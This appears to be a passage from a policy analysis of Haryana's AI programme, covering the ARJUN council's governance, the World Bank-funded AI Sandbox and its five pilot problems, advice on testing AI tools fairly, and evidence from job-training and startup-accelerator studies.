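Haryana could start work before the loan is signed. Program-for-Results rules let the Bank pay for some results achieved before signing, if the two sides agree on them in advance. The state could spend part of its Rs 142 crore on training now and claim some of the money back later. The risk is that the Bank might settle on different indicators or reject early results that nobody had recorded properly. Extending the programme to 2029 or 2030 would be safer. The cabinet can change the end date, and a later one looks likely unless the state cuts the plan back.

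The Early Warning System entry for the clean-air project, updated on 31 August 2026, appears to contradict this account. It lists the project as "Canceled", although the Bank had announced the signed loan in March. The Bank may have moved the project to a new number and closed the old one, or the database may be wrong. Saini reviewed the project in June, and Punjab Kesari reported in December that the state was going ahead with it, so the label probably does not reflect the project's actual status. This discrepancy is also a good reason not to rely on a single database for the AI programme.

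### ARJUN's two jobs

ARJUN, the AI for Resilient Jobs, Urban Air Quality and Next-Gen Skills Council, is a not-for-profit company under Section 8 of India's Companies Act, 2013. It must put any surplus back into its work and can't pay dividends. Hartron handled its incorporation.

The cabinet decided that the Chief Principal Secretary to the Chief Minister, the most senior official in Saini's office, would chair the company. The Tribune's report on the clean-air loan names him as Rajesh Khullar, who represented India, Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka on the Bank's board from 2020 to 2023. Ganesan, however, has described Saini as the chairman. Saini may head a wider council while Khullar chairs the company's board, but the published accounts don't explain the discrepancy. Either way, the Chief Minister's office controls ARJUN.

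ARJUN also uses outside help. According to Aparajita, the consulting firm GDi Partners supports Ganesan, who also runs Hartron.

The main argument for a single company is that air pollution and AI both involve several departments. To clean the air, the state has to change buses, farms, factories and building sites, and officials in one department can't give orders to another. The Early Warning System entry lists the environment department as the agency in charge of the clean-air project, but the state later gave the job to ARJUN. The Bank's team leaders for the project, Sharlene Chichgar, Laghu Parashar and Saumya Srivastava, praised this decision in the Bank's December 2025 announcement as a "forward-looking approach" to coordinating and monitoring the agencies involved. They had prepared the loan and wanted it to succeed, so their praise isn't independent, but the reasoning is sound. The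 AI programme has the same problem, because it needs the health, farm and education departments to share records and try new tools.

A shared company should also be cheaper. The Bank's rules on purchasing, accounts and safeguards take time to learn, and a separate team of specialists for the AI programme would be hard to justify for a Rs 332 crore loan. Khullar's years on the Bank's board should help, since he knows how its directors assess proposals.

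The clean-air project could also take staff time away from the AI work. It costs nearly eight times as much and already has a signed loan. If a clean-air milestone is late, Ganesan's staff will sensibly deal with it before an AI course that has no loan yet.

There seems to be little published criticism of ARJUN itself. Concerns about its accountability come mainly from its design and from the record of other public bodies in Haryana. CAG's *Report No. 1 of 2026* (2026), an audit of the state's finances by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, has an appendix on autonomous bodies with overdue accounts up to 2024-25. Without up-to-date accounts, legislators can't tell how such a body has spent public money. The appendix is evidence of a wider problem in Haryana, but not of wrongdoing at ARJUN. ARJUN can't have been late for that period, since the finance committee approved its creation only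 in April 2025, after the financial year had ended.

If the state owns or controls ARJUN, as it almost certainly does, the Comptroller and Auditor General appoints its auditor under company law. India's right-to-information law should also apply, because it covers bodies that a government owns, controls or substantially finances. But these safeguards work slowly. A citizen can wait months for an answer to an information request, and an audit usually comes after the company has spent the money.

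The overlapping jobs at the top are a more immediate concern. ARJUN may well hire Hartron, which would make Ganesan responsible for both the customer and the supplier. The independent checks under Program-for-Results carry a similar risk. If ARJUN chooses and pays the agency that verifies its results, the agency will have a reason to please ARJUN. The Bank could reduce this risk by insisting on approving the agency and by publishing its reports in full.

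People who believe that a Bank-financed project has harmed them, or is likely to, can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, which investigates whether the Bank has followed its own policies. The Early Warning System entry for the clean-air project lists the project number, the names of Bank staff and the project documents, including a draft assessment of the environmental and social systems. Residents worried about how the AI programme might use their household records don't yet seem to have a comparable public file.

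## Pilot tests: the AI Sandbox

The programme's loan is still pending, but one related project, the AI Sandbox, has begun. Saini opened it in Gurugram on 1 June 2026, and the World Bank funds it in full. Rediff reports that the state sees it as a "test before invest" platform. This is sensible because software demonstrations usually run on tidy examples, and a department that buys a product based on one may later find that it doesn't work with the department's own records.

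For example, the state could test a tool that sorts complaints by running it on last year's complaints while officials handled this year's as usual. If the tool failed, the state would lose some time and the Bank some money, but nobody would miss a pension payment.

### From a problem to a purchase

A department first describes a problem. Officials and consultants then check what records the department holds and whether a tool could use them, and they write a brief for outside firms. Startups, technology companies, research institutions and groups of these can apply. According to Elets eGov, departmental experts and programme committees judge the applications and choose one provider for each problem. The provider signs an agreement, gets access to the data, and builds and tests its tool within a fixed period. A tool that passes moves to a pilot in the department, and the state then decides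 whether to use it more widely.

The committees choose a provider before its tool has been tested on Haryana's data. They therefore have to rely on written proposals and earlier work, which favours firms that are good at writing proposals. Ganesan told ThePrint that the government would "implement the best solutions that come up", but with only one provider chosen for each problem, the state doesn't find out how rival tools would have performed on the same records.

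The state has decent reasons to pick only one firm. Every extra firm with access to citizens' records adds some privacy risk, and departments have few people to spare for helping outsiders. The state could still ask three or four shortlisted firms to run their tools on a small set of anonymised complaints, and choose one based on the results.

The plan is to name the winners at a public summit before any testing. Once a minister has congratulated a firm on stage, officials will find it harder to say six months later that its tool doesn't work.

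Ganesan said that the selected firms would get money from the Bank to scale up and deploy their tools. Neither the Bank nor the state seems to have published the sandbox's budget or the amount for each firm. Ganesan also said that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were willing to provide free cloud computing for the pilots. Saini honoured an employee of each company at the launch, according to Asianet Newsable. Free computing can hide what a tool will cost later, because the department will start paying when the free period ends, and a startup that builds on one company's cloud may find it expensive to move. Each test should record what the tool would cost at normal prices.

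It is also unclear how a successful test would lead to a purchase. Indian public bodies normally have to invite competing bids, and a firm that has worked with a department's data for months has a large advantage over other bidders. If the state buys from that firm directly, the June 2026 contest in effect served as the tender, and firms should have known that when deciding whether to apply.

### The consultancy behind the briefs

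MicroSave Consulting, a consultancy that has published a short account of its work, did much of the preparation. Its staff talked to departments about their difficulties, reviewed the available datasets and assessed "data readiness", meaning whether the records are complete and consistent enough for a tool to use. They then turned the departments' needs into briefs for innovators. The consultancy also expected to help write the application guidelines and the criteria for choosing firms. Its list of qualities to look for includes a good fit with the problem, technical feasibility, data readiness and responsible AI practices, but not running cost.

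The consultancy took part in the work, so its account is good evidence of who did what, but the consultancy also has a commercial interest in presenting the work well. The account leaves out the findings of the data review, which would be more useful to the public than a description of the process. For instance, if a third of the road photographs had no location attached, firms should know that before they build anything that uses them.

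According to the consultancy, firms would test their tools on "approved, controlled, or representative" public-sector data. "Representative" could mean a sample of real records or artificial records that resemble them. Artificial records protect privacy, but they tend to leave out the misspelt names, blurred photographs and half-empty forms that cause problems in practice. A tool that passes tests on artificial records would still need to be tested on real ones.

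If a consultancy that wrote the briefs and helped choose the firms also judged the finished tests, it would be assessing its own choices. An Indian university with no part in the selection could judge them instead at modest cost.

### The five opening problems

The five tools would mostly set who or what gets attention first, and none would determine who qualifies for a benefit, which makes them reasonable to start with. Mistakes can still do harm, because wrongly prioritising one case delays others.

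Jansamvad, the state's grievance platform, receives tens of thousands of complaints a month about pensions, electricity, water, roads and the police. The AI tool would read each complaint, mark the urgent ones, link repeats and send each one to the right department. Its worst error would probably be to treat two people's complaints as one. Two widows in the same village may describe a missing pension in nearly the same words, and if the tool discards the second widow's complaint as a duplicate, nobody may look at her case. The tool should link similar complaints without closing any of them.

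At the launch, Ganesan argued for the sandbox by telling the story of Jai Bhagwan, a man from Bohar village in Rohtak district who applied for an old-age pension and died while offices were still passing his file back and forth. The case came to light during a review of the CM Window, another of the state's grievance platforms. It is a stronger argument for faster government than for this tool. Sorting software might have brought a complaint about the file to a senior official sooner, but it couldn't have made any office approve the pension, and none of the five problems covers pension applications themselves.

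**Road damage.** People can report potholes through the state's Mhari Sadak app. The tool would use their photographs and locations to rate the damage and move the worst stretches up the repair list. In ThePrint's example, 200 complaints about one road in a week would alert engineers, and an engineer would still approve the work order. Counting complaints favours busy roads and places where more people have smartphones. A village road with a deep hole and three reports could wait behind a Gurugram road with a shallow hole and 200 reports. Engineers could check for this bias by inspecting a random sample of roads that nobody had reported. The sandbox's road problem covers only repairs, although Punjab Kesari said in a 7 June headline that data would now show where to build roads.

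**Teacher deployment.** Some of Haryana's schools have too many teachers and others have only one. The tool would use enrolment, dropout rates and geography to suggest where the education department should post its staff. Errors would be hard to spot and slow to correct, because a school that loses a good mathematics teacher in July may not see the effect until exam results the next year. Enrolment could also be a misleading guide, because parents often take their children out of schools that are short of teachers. A tool that follows enrolment would then recommend even fewer teachers for those schools. The department would need to consider how many children live nearby as well as how many are enrolled.

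**Medical images.** District hospitals have few radiologists and long queues of scans to read. The Tribune's *Haryana CM Nayab Singh Saini launches AI Sandbox in Gurugram* reports that AI would help doctors put high-risk cases first, and Saini spoke of finding serious illness early. Ganesan's description of the problem includes both ordering the queue and "screening support", which carry very different risks. If the tool only orders the queue, a radiologist still reads every scan, and an error causes a delay, which can be serious for someone with a brain bleed. If the tool screens people and sends home those who look healthy, an ill person it misses may never see a doctor.

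**Water complaints.** The tool would group complaints about leaks and failed supply by place and time, so that engineers could find the one broken pipe behind 40 separate reports. It would affect where repair crews go first, so a wrong grouping could send a crew to the wrong street while the real leak continued. MicroSave Consulting describes the problem differently, as "water quality risk", which needs laboratory samples and where mistakes could be much more serious. Complaints are a poor guide to contamination because fluoride and many dangerous bacteria have no taste or smell. The consultancy wrote its account before applications opened, so the state may have switched to complaints later, perhaps because it had more data on them. Applicants would need different skills for the two problems.

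Saini plans to add more departments later, including agriculture, transport, revenue and social welfare. Social welfare tools could affect who receives a benefit, and any errors in the family ID would carry over into those tools.

### What a sound test needs

A tool that sends 88% of complaints to the right department is an improvement if clerks manage 75%, but not if they manage 93%, so the state has to measure its current performance before the tool arrives. It should also test a cheap alternative, a general-purpose AI model given a page of instructions. Such models can already sort short Hindi texts, and if one does as well as the startup's product, the state has no reason to buy the product.

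People who complain want the problem fixed, and correct sorting is also only a step towards that. Once a tool has sorted old complaints well, the state could use it on a random half of new ones and handle the rest in the usual way. If both halves take 40 days to resolve, sorting wasn't causing the delay.

The tool also has to be tested on new data, because a model can score very well on the complaints it was trained on and badly on others. The usual remedy is to withhold some records from the firm and use them for the test. For complaints, the firm could train its tool on everything up to March 2026 and the state could test it on later months. For scans, all images of one patient should go into either the training set or the test set, or the tool may do well partly by recognising the patient.

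This method doesn't suit teacher deployment, because past postings show what officials did, not necessarily what they should have done. A tool that copied old postings perfectly would also copy the shortages. In a fairer test, experienced education officers from elsewhere might compare two posting plans for the same district without knowing which came from the software.

An overall accuracy figure can hide poor results for some groups. For example, if a tool routed 90% of complaints correctly when people wrote in standard Hindi but only 60% when they wrote in Haryanvi, the local dialect, and one complaint in ten was in Haryanvi, its overall accuracy would still be 87%. Haryana should therefore publish error rates by language, district and sex, and for scans, also by age and type of machine.

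Before a test begins, the state should write down what would end it. For a tool that sorts complaints, the rule could be to stop if it marks urgent cases as routine more often than clerks do for two weeks in a row. Without such a rule, everyone involved will have reasons to continue. The firm wants a contract, the department has put in months of work, and the Bank wants a success to show other governments. Haryana isn't paying, so it also has less reason than usual to stop a failing test.

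### A screening example

Haryana has used AI against tuberculosis (TB) for several years. ThePrint reports that one tool, used since April 2023 to help patients keep up their treatment, has flagged 18,591 patients as high-risk. Another tool combines TB records with more than 20 other indicators to find places at higher risk, and has flagged 2,111 villages and urban wards. According to Devdiscourse's *Haryana Pioneers AI-Driven TB Detection*, the state planned to take handheld X-ray devices with AI software to these places and examine people there, including those without symptoms. These counts don't show how often the tools were right.

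Even a good tool can produce mostly false alarms when few people are ill. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the state screens 100,000 people, of whom 1% are ill, and the tool catches 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. It would flag 900 ill people and 4,950 healthy ones.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Cleared by the tool | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
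| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 people flagged are ill, or about 15%. The tool wrongly flags a small share of healthy people, but there are 99 healthy people for every ill one, so false alarms outnumber true ones by more than five to one. A firm could advertise this tool as 95% accurate because it classifies 94,950 people correctly. A tool that cleared everybody would be 99% accurate, yet it would miss every ill person. A health department therefore learns almost nothing from a single accuracy figure and should ask for all four numbers in the body of the table.

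Whether 4,950 false alarms are acceptable depends on the follow-up. The TB plan includes 150 donated machines for molecular tests, which can confirm the disease from a sputum sample. Spread evenly, 5,850 tests would come to a manageable 39 per machine, and giving a sample does no harm beyond the worry and a lost morning. If the next step were a biopsy or months of strong drugs, the tool would be unacceptable. The 100 ill people whom the tool clears are more worrying, because someone with a cough may put off seeing a doctor after a negative result.

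The share of alarms that are correct also depends on who is screened. Among patients with symptoms at a hospital, perhaps 10% would have the disease. With the same error rates, the tool would flag 9,000 ill people and 4,500 healthy ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. In villages where 0.3% of people are ill, it would flag 270 ill people and 4,985 healthy ones, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. If a startup tests its tool on hospital scans and the state then uses it in villages, the tool will be far less useful there than it appeared in the test.

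Measuring the 90% detection rate also takes many people. If a tool catches 45 of 50 ill patients in a trial, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 80% to about 96%. If 1% of people are ill, finding those 50 patients means screening about 5,000 people, and comparing men with women, or one district with another, takes several times as many. A complaint tool could produce a useful first result from old records in a few weeks, while a careful trial of a screening tool would probably take most of a year.

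### What has happened since June

Six months after the launch, neither the state nor the Bank seems to have published the number of applicants, the names of any selected firms or any test results. The state planned to name the winners at a June summit, probably the Haryana AI Summit 2026 that Aparajita mentions in Elets eGov, but there seem to be no reports of winners from it. 5 Dariya News names no firms in its account of Saini's 20 June review either.

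The timetable was not very realistic. The state invited proposals on 1 June and planned to announce the winners by about 21 June, which left less than three weeks for firms to apply and for committees to judge the applications. That might be enough for a tool that sorts complaints, but it is very little for one that reads medical scans, because a committee would want to check the medical evidence. If the state took longer than planned, it probably made better choices.

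The Bank had planned to show the sandbox at the "Korea Digital Summit", which was almost certainly the World Bank's *Global AI and Digital Summit* (2026). The Bank and two Korean ministries co-hosted that summit in Seoul on the same dates, 19 to 22 October. The announced speakers for its two public sessions included the Bank's president, Ajay Banga, and ministers from Nigeria, Togo and Indonesia, but nobody from Haryana. The Bank may have presented the sandbox in one of the other sessions, which were by invitation only. There seems to be no published report that it did, or that Saini attended.

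The most likely explanation for this silence is that the work is running late. Complaints are easy to test on, and six months was enough time for a first result from Jansamvad. The tests have not necessarily failed, because agreements on data take time, firms may want to keep early results private, and the government may have chosen five good providers but see no need to announce them until the tools work. The sandbox shows that Haryana can organise a competition, but until the state publishes something, it provides no evidence that any of the five tools would improve a public service.

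### Other public AI contests in India

Telangana, a state in southern India, has a similar scheme. *AI for public good*, a World Economic Forum article by Pachouri and Malhotra, describes TGDeX, which combines a public data portal, a sandbox and a library of uses for AI. Telangana also ran a challenge on six departmental priorities, including a tool to spot irregularities in property registration documents as they arrive. The article covers the aims of these schemes but gives no results. Shivangi Malhotra also works for MicroSave Consulting, so the praise for sandboxes comes partly from a firm that helps governments set them up.

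Telangana's arrangement has one advantage on paper over Haryana's, because its standing data portal lets researchers and firms without a contract work on the same records. An outsider can then check a winner's results or try a cheaper method. Haryana releases data to its chosen provider after signing an agreement. That caution is right for medical scans and for complaints with names in them. Road photographs are much less sensitive, and the state could publish most of them after blurring faces and number plates.

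For scans, Haryana could also use BODH, a national platform that India's National Health Authority has launched with academic partners to support health AI while protecting patients' privacy. Its full name describes it as a benchmarking platform, and the sandbox lacks a common test for comparing several firms' tools. Benchmarking wouldn't replace a trial in Haryana's own hospitals, but it could rule out weak tools before the state's radiologists spent time on them.

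The national government has been more open about its own contests, at least about who took part. In August 2024, IndiaAI, the body behind the national mission, issued rules for a three-stage innovation challenge, beginning with an initial submission and screening. The Press Information Bureau's *List of team selected for next stage of IndiaAI Innovation challenge* names more than 20 teams, including the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. Because several teams remained after the first round, the organisers could compare their work before choosing a winner. The list gives only names, but it lets journalists and losing firms ask how the chosen teams got on, which is not yet possible in Haryana.

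On 13 May 2026 the government honoured the winners of a hackathon on deciding hospitals' public health insurance claims, as Punjab Kesari's *IndiaAI Mission, NHA felicitate winners of AI hackathon to boost claims processing* (2026) reports. The National Health Authority organised it with the IndiaAI Mission and the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru to make decisions on claims faster and more accurate and to catch fraud. Winning a hackathon doesn't prove that a tool will work in a claims office. But old insurance claims are good test material because each has a recorded decision, and an auditor can re-examine a sample to see whether those decisions were right. Jansamvad's old complaints would allow much the same check.

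## Evaluations of similar schemes: job training and startup incubation

Haryana has not yet reported training anyone or incubating any startups under the programme, so the best evidence of its likely results comes from similar schemes. That evidence gives only a rough idea of what one lakh AI trainees and 100 startups might gain, because most of the courses studied taught trades such as tailoring or beauty work, and the most detailed startup study comes from Chile.

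### What job training usually achieves

Economists usually test a job training course by offering places to a random selection of applicants, then comparing their jobs and pay with those of the other applicants a year or so later. Because the selection is random, the two groups should be alike at the start, so any later difference probably comes from the course.

McKenzie (2017), in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?*, reviewed 12 evaluations of vocational training from eight countries. On average, offering someone a course raised their chance of having a job by 2.3 percentage points. Only three of nine studies found a statistically significant rise in employment. Earnings rose 17% on average, but from such a low base that the gain was just $19 a month. Most of the courses cost between $500 and $1,700 per person, or roughly $17,000 to $60,000 for each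 extra person in work.

McKenzie is an economist at the World Bank, which has financed a great deal of skills training, so he had no obvious reason to play down the results. He also gives reasons to think the true effects are smaller. Nearly all the studies lost touch with at least 18% of their participants, and trainees who had found no work may have been the least willing to answer questions. In several studies that followed people for longer, the gains shrank.

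A lottery also can't easily show whether trainees took jobs from other people. If a Gurugram firm has one opening for a junior data analyst and hires a graduate of the state's course instead of another applicant, the study records an extra job, but total employment in Haryana is the same either way. This matters more when a state trains one lakh people for the same few kinds of work than when a charity trains a few hundred women.

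Later results are a little better. Carranza and McKenzie report an average employment gain of 4 percentage points across a larger set of studies. Levy Yeyati et al. found that about a third of the estimated effects were positive and statistically significant across a wider range of labour-market programmes. Programmes did better when the economy was growing and unemployment was low. Programme length, payments to participants and individual follow-up also mattered. Haryana can't control the economy, but it can choose longer courses and closer follow-up, though both cost more.

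If Haryana offered places to one lakh people and matched these averages, between 2,300 and 4,000 more people would have jobs. That is a poor forecast for trainees who already work, such as an accountant taking an AI course. They will probably still have jobs afterwards, so the state would have to look at their pay instead.

### Two trials in Indian cities

*Learning and Earning* (Maitra and Mani, 2014) tested a six-month tailoring course that two charities ran in poor districts of Delhi. The charities received 658 applications from women aged 18 to 39 and drew lots to offer places to two-thirds of them. Six months after the course ended, the women with offers were 6 percentage points more likely to be employed than the others, and the gain was still there at 18 months. Their earnings rose by 150%, but this was only about Rs 138 a month because few of the women had earned much before.

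The course was also cheap, costing the charities Rs 1,910 per person, including sewing machines and teachers' pay. (McKenzie's review gives $13, but Rs 1,910 was about $38 at the time.) After adding the earnings women might have given up while they studied, Maitra and Mani calculated that the course would pay for itself in less than four years of continued work.

The offer of a place raised a woman's chance of completing a course by only 55 percentage points, so many of the lottery's winners never finished. The main obstacles were distance, money and child care, even though the training centre was on average a 12-minute walk away. This is a good argument for the skill centres for every district that Saini suggested in August, because a woman in Sirsa, at the far western end of the state, is unlikely to attend a class in Gurugram.

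Afridi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Skilling*, tested training for beauty work in a larger trial in Delhi and Bangalore. They recruited nearly 2,000 women between June 2023 and April 2024 and divided them at random into three groups. One took a beauty course, another took the same course with extra lessons in digital and workplace skills, and the third got no training. According to DP-WEE's *Improving Women's Work Opportunities* (2025), a preliminary report on the same trial, the beauty course had 189 hours of lessons and projects over about two months, followed by three months of on-the-job training. The extra lessons took 76 hours, including 28 on digital skills such as using social media.

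About ten months after the courses began, neither course had a significant effect on whether women worked. But women offered the longer course were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be self-employed than the untrained group, mostly in beauty work, and had earned Rs 1,071 more over the previous three months. The beauty course alone produced neither gain. Women in that group became less satisfied and less confident in their skills, perhaps because the training had raised hopes that were not met in the job market.

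The extra lessons also covered communication and customer service, so the trial can't prove that digital skills made the difference. Afridi and colleagues think they did, because the women used social media more for business but didn't become more confident. If they are right, the result is encouraging for Haryana trainees who will use AI in a trade, such as shopkeepers who learn to use an AI assistant for stock and billing. The women in the trial were likewise learning to find customers by phone for a trade they were learning at the same time. The comparison doesn't extend to school-leavers who study only AI.

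The researchers estimate that the longer course would recoup its cost within ten years of continued employment. Ten years is a reasonable payback period for a hairdressing course because the trade changes slowly, but it is very long for an AI course.

Giving trainees honest information about jobs may be a cheap way to improve training schemes. DDU-GKY, a national training scheme for rural youth, guarantees every trainee a job, yet Chakravorty et al. (2024) report that only about 60% of its 1.3 million trainees had got one. In Bihar and Jharkhand, they tested two short sessions that told trainees the title, employer, location and pay of the jobs on offer. According to the International Growth Centre's *Informing youth about job opportunities to make training programmes more effective*, these details brought trainees' expectations closer to reality and helped them stay in their jobs. Saini's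 promise of easy placements for AI Gurukul students could easily make their expectations less realistic and make them less likely to stay in their jobs.

### The audit of India's main skills scheme

Teaching one lakh people well is harder than teaching a few hundred women. The national government's largest attempt at training on this scale is Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), which began in 2015. *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025), by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, reports that the scheme spent Rs 9,261 crore and certified 1.10 crore people in its first three phases, up to 2022. About half of them took no course and were certified for skills they already had.

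Of the 56 lakh people the scheme trained and certified, 41% found jobs. The share was 17% in the first phase, 51% in the second and 13% in the third. In the state-managed part of the scheme, the share ranged from 0.7% in Rajasthan to 49% in Assam among the eight states the auditors selected, which did not include Haryana. The audit had no comparison group, so the 41% includes people who would have found work without the course.

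The records behind these figures were also very poor. In the second and third phases, the bank details of 94.5% of participants were blank or invalid. The auditors tried to survey 4,330 trainees by email and text message and got 171 replies by email, of which 131 came from a single address or from the training organisations.

In Kerala, two training firms claimed to have found jobs for 49 people at three companies. The companies told auditors that they had hired five of them and had not issued the appointment letters for the rest. The state government recovered Rs 22.33 lakh from the training firms and blacklisted them.

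The skills ministry said that it had stopped requiring bank details because of practical problems, and that it paid trainees through accounts linked to Aadhaar, the national identity number. By October 2024 it had paid about 64% of the people certified in the second and third phases. It also pointed out, fairly, that many trainees were farmers or construction workers who were unlikely to have an email address. The ministry blamed Covid-19 for the low number of jobs, but the first phase ended years before the pandemic. In July 2022 the ministry itself had told the corporation running the scheme that the main cause was that courses had been chosen without checking what employers needed.

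For the fourth phase, the ministry promised identity checks through Aadhaar and a year of follow-up after certification. In October 2024, the auditors still found more than 2.72 lakh blank email fields in the new data for 9.45 lakh certified trainees. The ministry had also stopped treating a job as the final result of the training, which removes a reason both to forge appointment letters and to help trainees find work.

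The Kerala case is the most useful part of the audit for Haryana, because the World Bank may pay the state by results. The last 20% of the training firms' fee depended on placements, which gave firms a reason to forge letters, since that was easier than finding trainees jobs. An inspector who read only the paperwork would have approved it. Haryana could prevent most of this by telephoning a random sample of trainees and their employers every three months, which would cost very little.

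### What Rs 47,400 per person would buy

The state hasn't published a training budget. Spending the programme's entire outlay on training would allow Rs 47,400 for each of the one lakh trainees. Half the outlay would allow Rs 23,700 each, and a quarter about Rs 11,900.

| Training | Length | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring course in Delhi, 2010–11, from Maitra and Mani | Six months, up to two hours a day | Rs 1,910 |
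| PMKVY courses, 2015–22, from figures by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India | Mostly 200–600 hours | Between Rs 8,400 and Rs 16,500 |
| Courses in several developing countries, from McKenzie | Often three to six months | $500–1,700, or about Rs 45,000–1,53,000 |
| Haryana, if half the outlay goes to training | Not announced | Rs 23,700 |

The PMKVY range is an estimate. Dividing the scheme's total spending by everyone it certified gives Rs 8,400 per person, but some of those people only received a certificate, which should cost less than a course. Dividing it by only the people who took a course gives Rs 16,500, so the true cost of a course is probably in between. All these prices are several years old and would be higher today.

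By Indian standards, Rs 23,700 would pay for a decent short course, but it would be tight for advanced AI training, mainly because of the cost of teachers. When the auditors surveyed schools and colleges that ran PMKVY courses, 24% of the 761 that replied had trouble finding trainers. The scheme allowed Rs 2.4 lakh a year for a trainer of 120 people, or Rs 2,000 per trainee. Someone who can teach people to build AI systems could earn far more at a Gurugram company. If Haryana paid such a teacher Rs 1 lakh a month to train 120 people a year, the cost would be Rs 10,000 per trainee, not counting rooms, computers and exams.

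Online courses would cost much less, but most people who sign up for them don't finish. FutureSkills PRIME is a national programme that retrains IT workers in AI and other new technologies. By August 2025, according to PIB, 18.56 lakh people had signed up on its website and 3.37 lakh (18%) had completed a course. Some of the others were presumably still studying, and signing up takes little effort. But at an 18% completion rate, Haryana would need about 5.5 lakh sign-ups, or one in every 56 residents, to get one lakh completions.

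Advanced training has been slow to fill even when the national government pays for it. The IndiaAI Mission plans to support 13,500 students, from undergraduates to doctoral researchers, but just over 200 had received fellowships by July 2025.

Counting school pupils would be a much easier way to reach the target. CBSE, the national school board, offers a 15-hour AI module from Class VI. The module may be worthwhile, but it wouldn't affect anyone's job for years.

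A mixture of short and long courses would be more sensible. As an invented example, the state could give 90,000 people a short practical course at Rs 5,000 each and 10,000 people a six-month course at Rs 1 lakh each. This would cost Rs 145 crore, less than a third of the outlay. The state should report the two groups separately, because a combined total would hide how many people had learned enough to change jobs.

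Whether the courses are worth their cost depends on what trainees earn afterwards. If the average course cost Rs 23,700 and raised earnings by Rs 1,000 a month, it would pay for itself in about two years. With the gain of about Rs 357 a month measured in the Delhi and Bangalore trial, it would take five and a half years. Technology jobs pay better than beauty work, so a larger gain is possible, but only for trainees who get such jobs or do better in the jobs they already have.

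Haryana is unusually well placed to measure this. If about half of the applicants would have jobs anyway, reliably detecting a rise of 2.3 percentage points takes around 15,000 people, half with places on a course and half without. Few charities could run a trial that large. Haryana plans to train one lakh people, so it could do it by drawing lots whenever a course has too many applicants and offering those who miss out a place a year later. Saini already accepts the principle of testing before expanding. The Tribune reported that his 2026 budget included an AI-driven "Digital College" as a pilot, with ten more institutions to follow if it succeeded.

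### Whether employers will want these skills

The main official forecast of India's AI workforce comes from an August 2024 NASSCOM report, quoted by PIB. It projected that the number of AI professionals would grow 15% a year, from 6–6.5 lakh to more than 12.5 lakh by 2027. Doubling at that rate takes five years, so the figures are consistent only if the starting number dates from about 2022. The forecast may therefore rest partly on a job market in which AI could do much less than it can today.

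It also describes how many workers India will have, not how many of them employers will hire. NASSCOM, Haryana's partner in the Gurugram centre, has members who benefit from a large supply of trained people even if some don't find work. PIB reported that 3.20 lakh people had enrolled or trained in AI and big data courses by August 2025. Haryana's target is nearly a third of that number, though the state has about 2% of India's population. Many of its trainees would need to look for work elsewhere or use AI in jobs outside the technology industry.

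There are some signs of demand. PIB reports that India has more than 1,800 global capability centres, over 500 of them focused on AI, and that 87% of enterprises use AI in some form. Gurugram should get a good share of any hiring by such centres. But a bank can use AI widely without recruiting anyone new, so these figures are weak evidence of how many beginners will find jobs.

The closest trial to AI training is *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment* (Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak, 2021), which studied an intensive part-time coding course for women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá. The course had more applicants than places, so a random group received scholarships that covered most of the fee. The course improved their coding and their chances of finding a technology job soon afterwards. AI models now write much of the routine code that companies then needed people to write, so a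 similar course might help beginners less today.

The optimistic argument is that training becomes more valuable as AI tools improve, because a person who can give an AI system a clear task and check its answer gets more done with a better model. Somebody also has to notice when the system is wrong, and a nurse, an engineer or a tax clerk with some AI training may be better at this than a programmer who knows nothing about hospitals, roads or tax. Software may also become cheap enough for small firms in Panipat or Hisar to order programs they could never afford before, which would create work for people who can supply them.

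However, the specific skills may not last. A course on one AI tool can go out of date before the trainee finishes it, and a syllabus that officials approve in 2026 may be outdated by 2028. AI can also now do the simple tasks on which companies used to train beginners, so a firm might stop hiring graduates even if it keeps all its experienced staff.

If AI doubles what each programmer can produce, a company will need as many programmers as before only if it wants twice as much software, and even then it may prefer experienced people. Haryana can't settle this question with a forecast from 2024. It would learn more by asking Gurugram's employers how many beginners they hired this year, what they paid them and which tasks they gave them.

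Short courses for people who already have a trade seem safer. They cost less, so they take less time to pay off, and trainees still have their trade if the AI lessons become outdated. For young people without a trade, the state could teach statistics, basic programming and ways to test an AI system's answers, which should stay useful longer than instructions for a particular product. It could also ask companies to commit to interviews or jobs before a course begins, to find out whether employers want the trainees before it spends the money.

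### What helped startups in Chile

Start-Up Chile, a government programme that began in 2010, gave young companies about $40,000 each and six months of shared office space without taking an ownership stake. About 20 of the roughly 100 companies in each round also got into its entrepreneurship school. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017) used this arrangement to study the effect of the money and office space separately from the effect of adding the school.

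Strong companies are more likely to win places, so comparing winners with losers would make almost any programme look good. Judges scored the applications, and the programme accepted a fixed number in each round. The researchers therefore compared companies just above the cut-off with those just below it. These companies were probably much alike, so a later difference between them could come from the programme. The researchers did the same for the school, which chose its members through a pitching competition. They had data on 3,258 applicants, 616 of which took part, and on 276 companies in the pitching competitions, 59 of which entered the school.

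The study found no evidence that the money and office space alone helped companies raise more funds, grow or survive. Combined with the school, however, they raised average funding from about $37,000 to $112,000 and average staff from 0.9 people to 1.8 over the 4.75 years after companies joined the programme.

Companies in the school had half-hour monthly meetings with programme staff, other founders and unpaid industry experts, where they set goals and had to report on their progress. They also met important visitors and appeared on the programme's website. Some of the benefit may have come from this publicity, because investors could treat a place in the school as a sign of quality. A place would be a weaker sign if every company got in, so Haryana might not get the Chilean result by offering the same mentoring to all 100 startups.

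Only 59 companies were in the school, so the exact figures are uncertain, and they apply best to companies near the cut-off. Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research, which is a reason for some caution. But a board member is unlikely to have wanted to find that the programme's main benefits, cash and office space, made no visible difference on their own.

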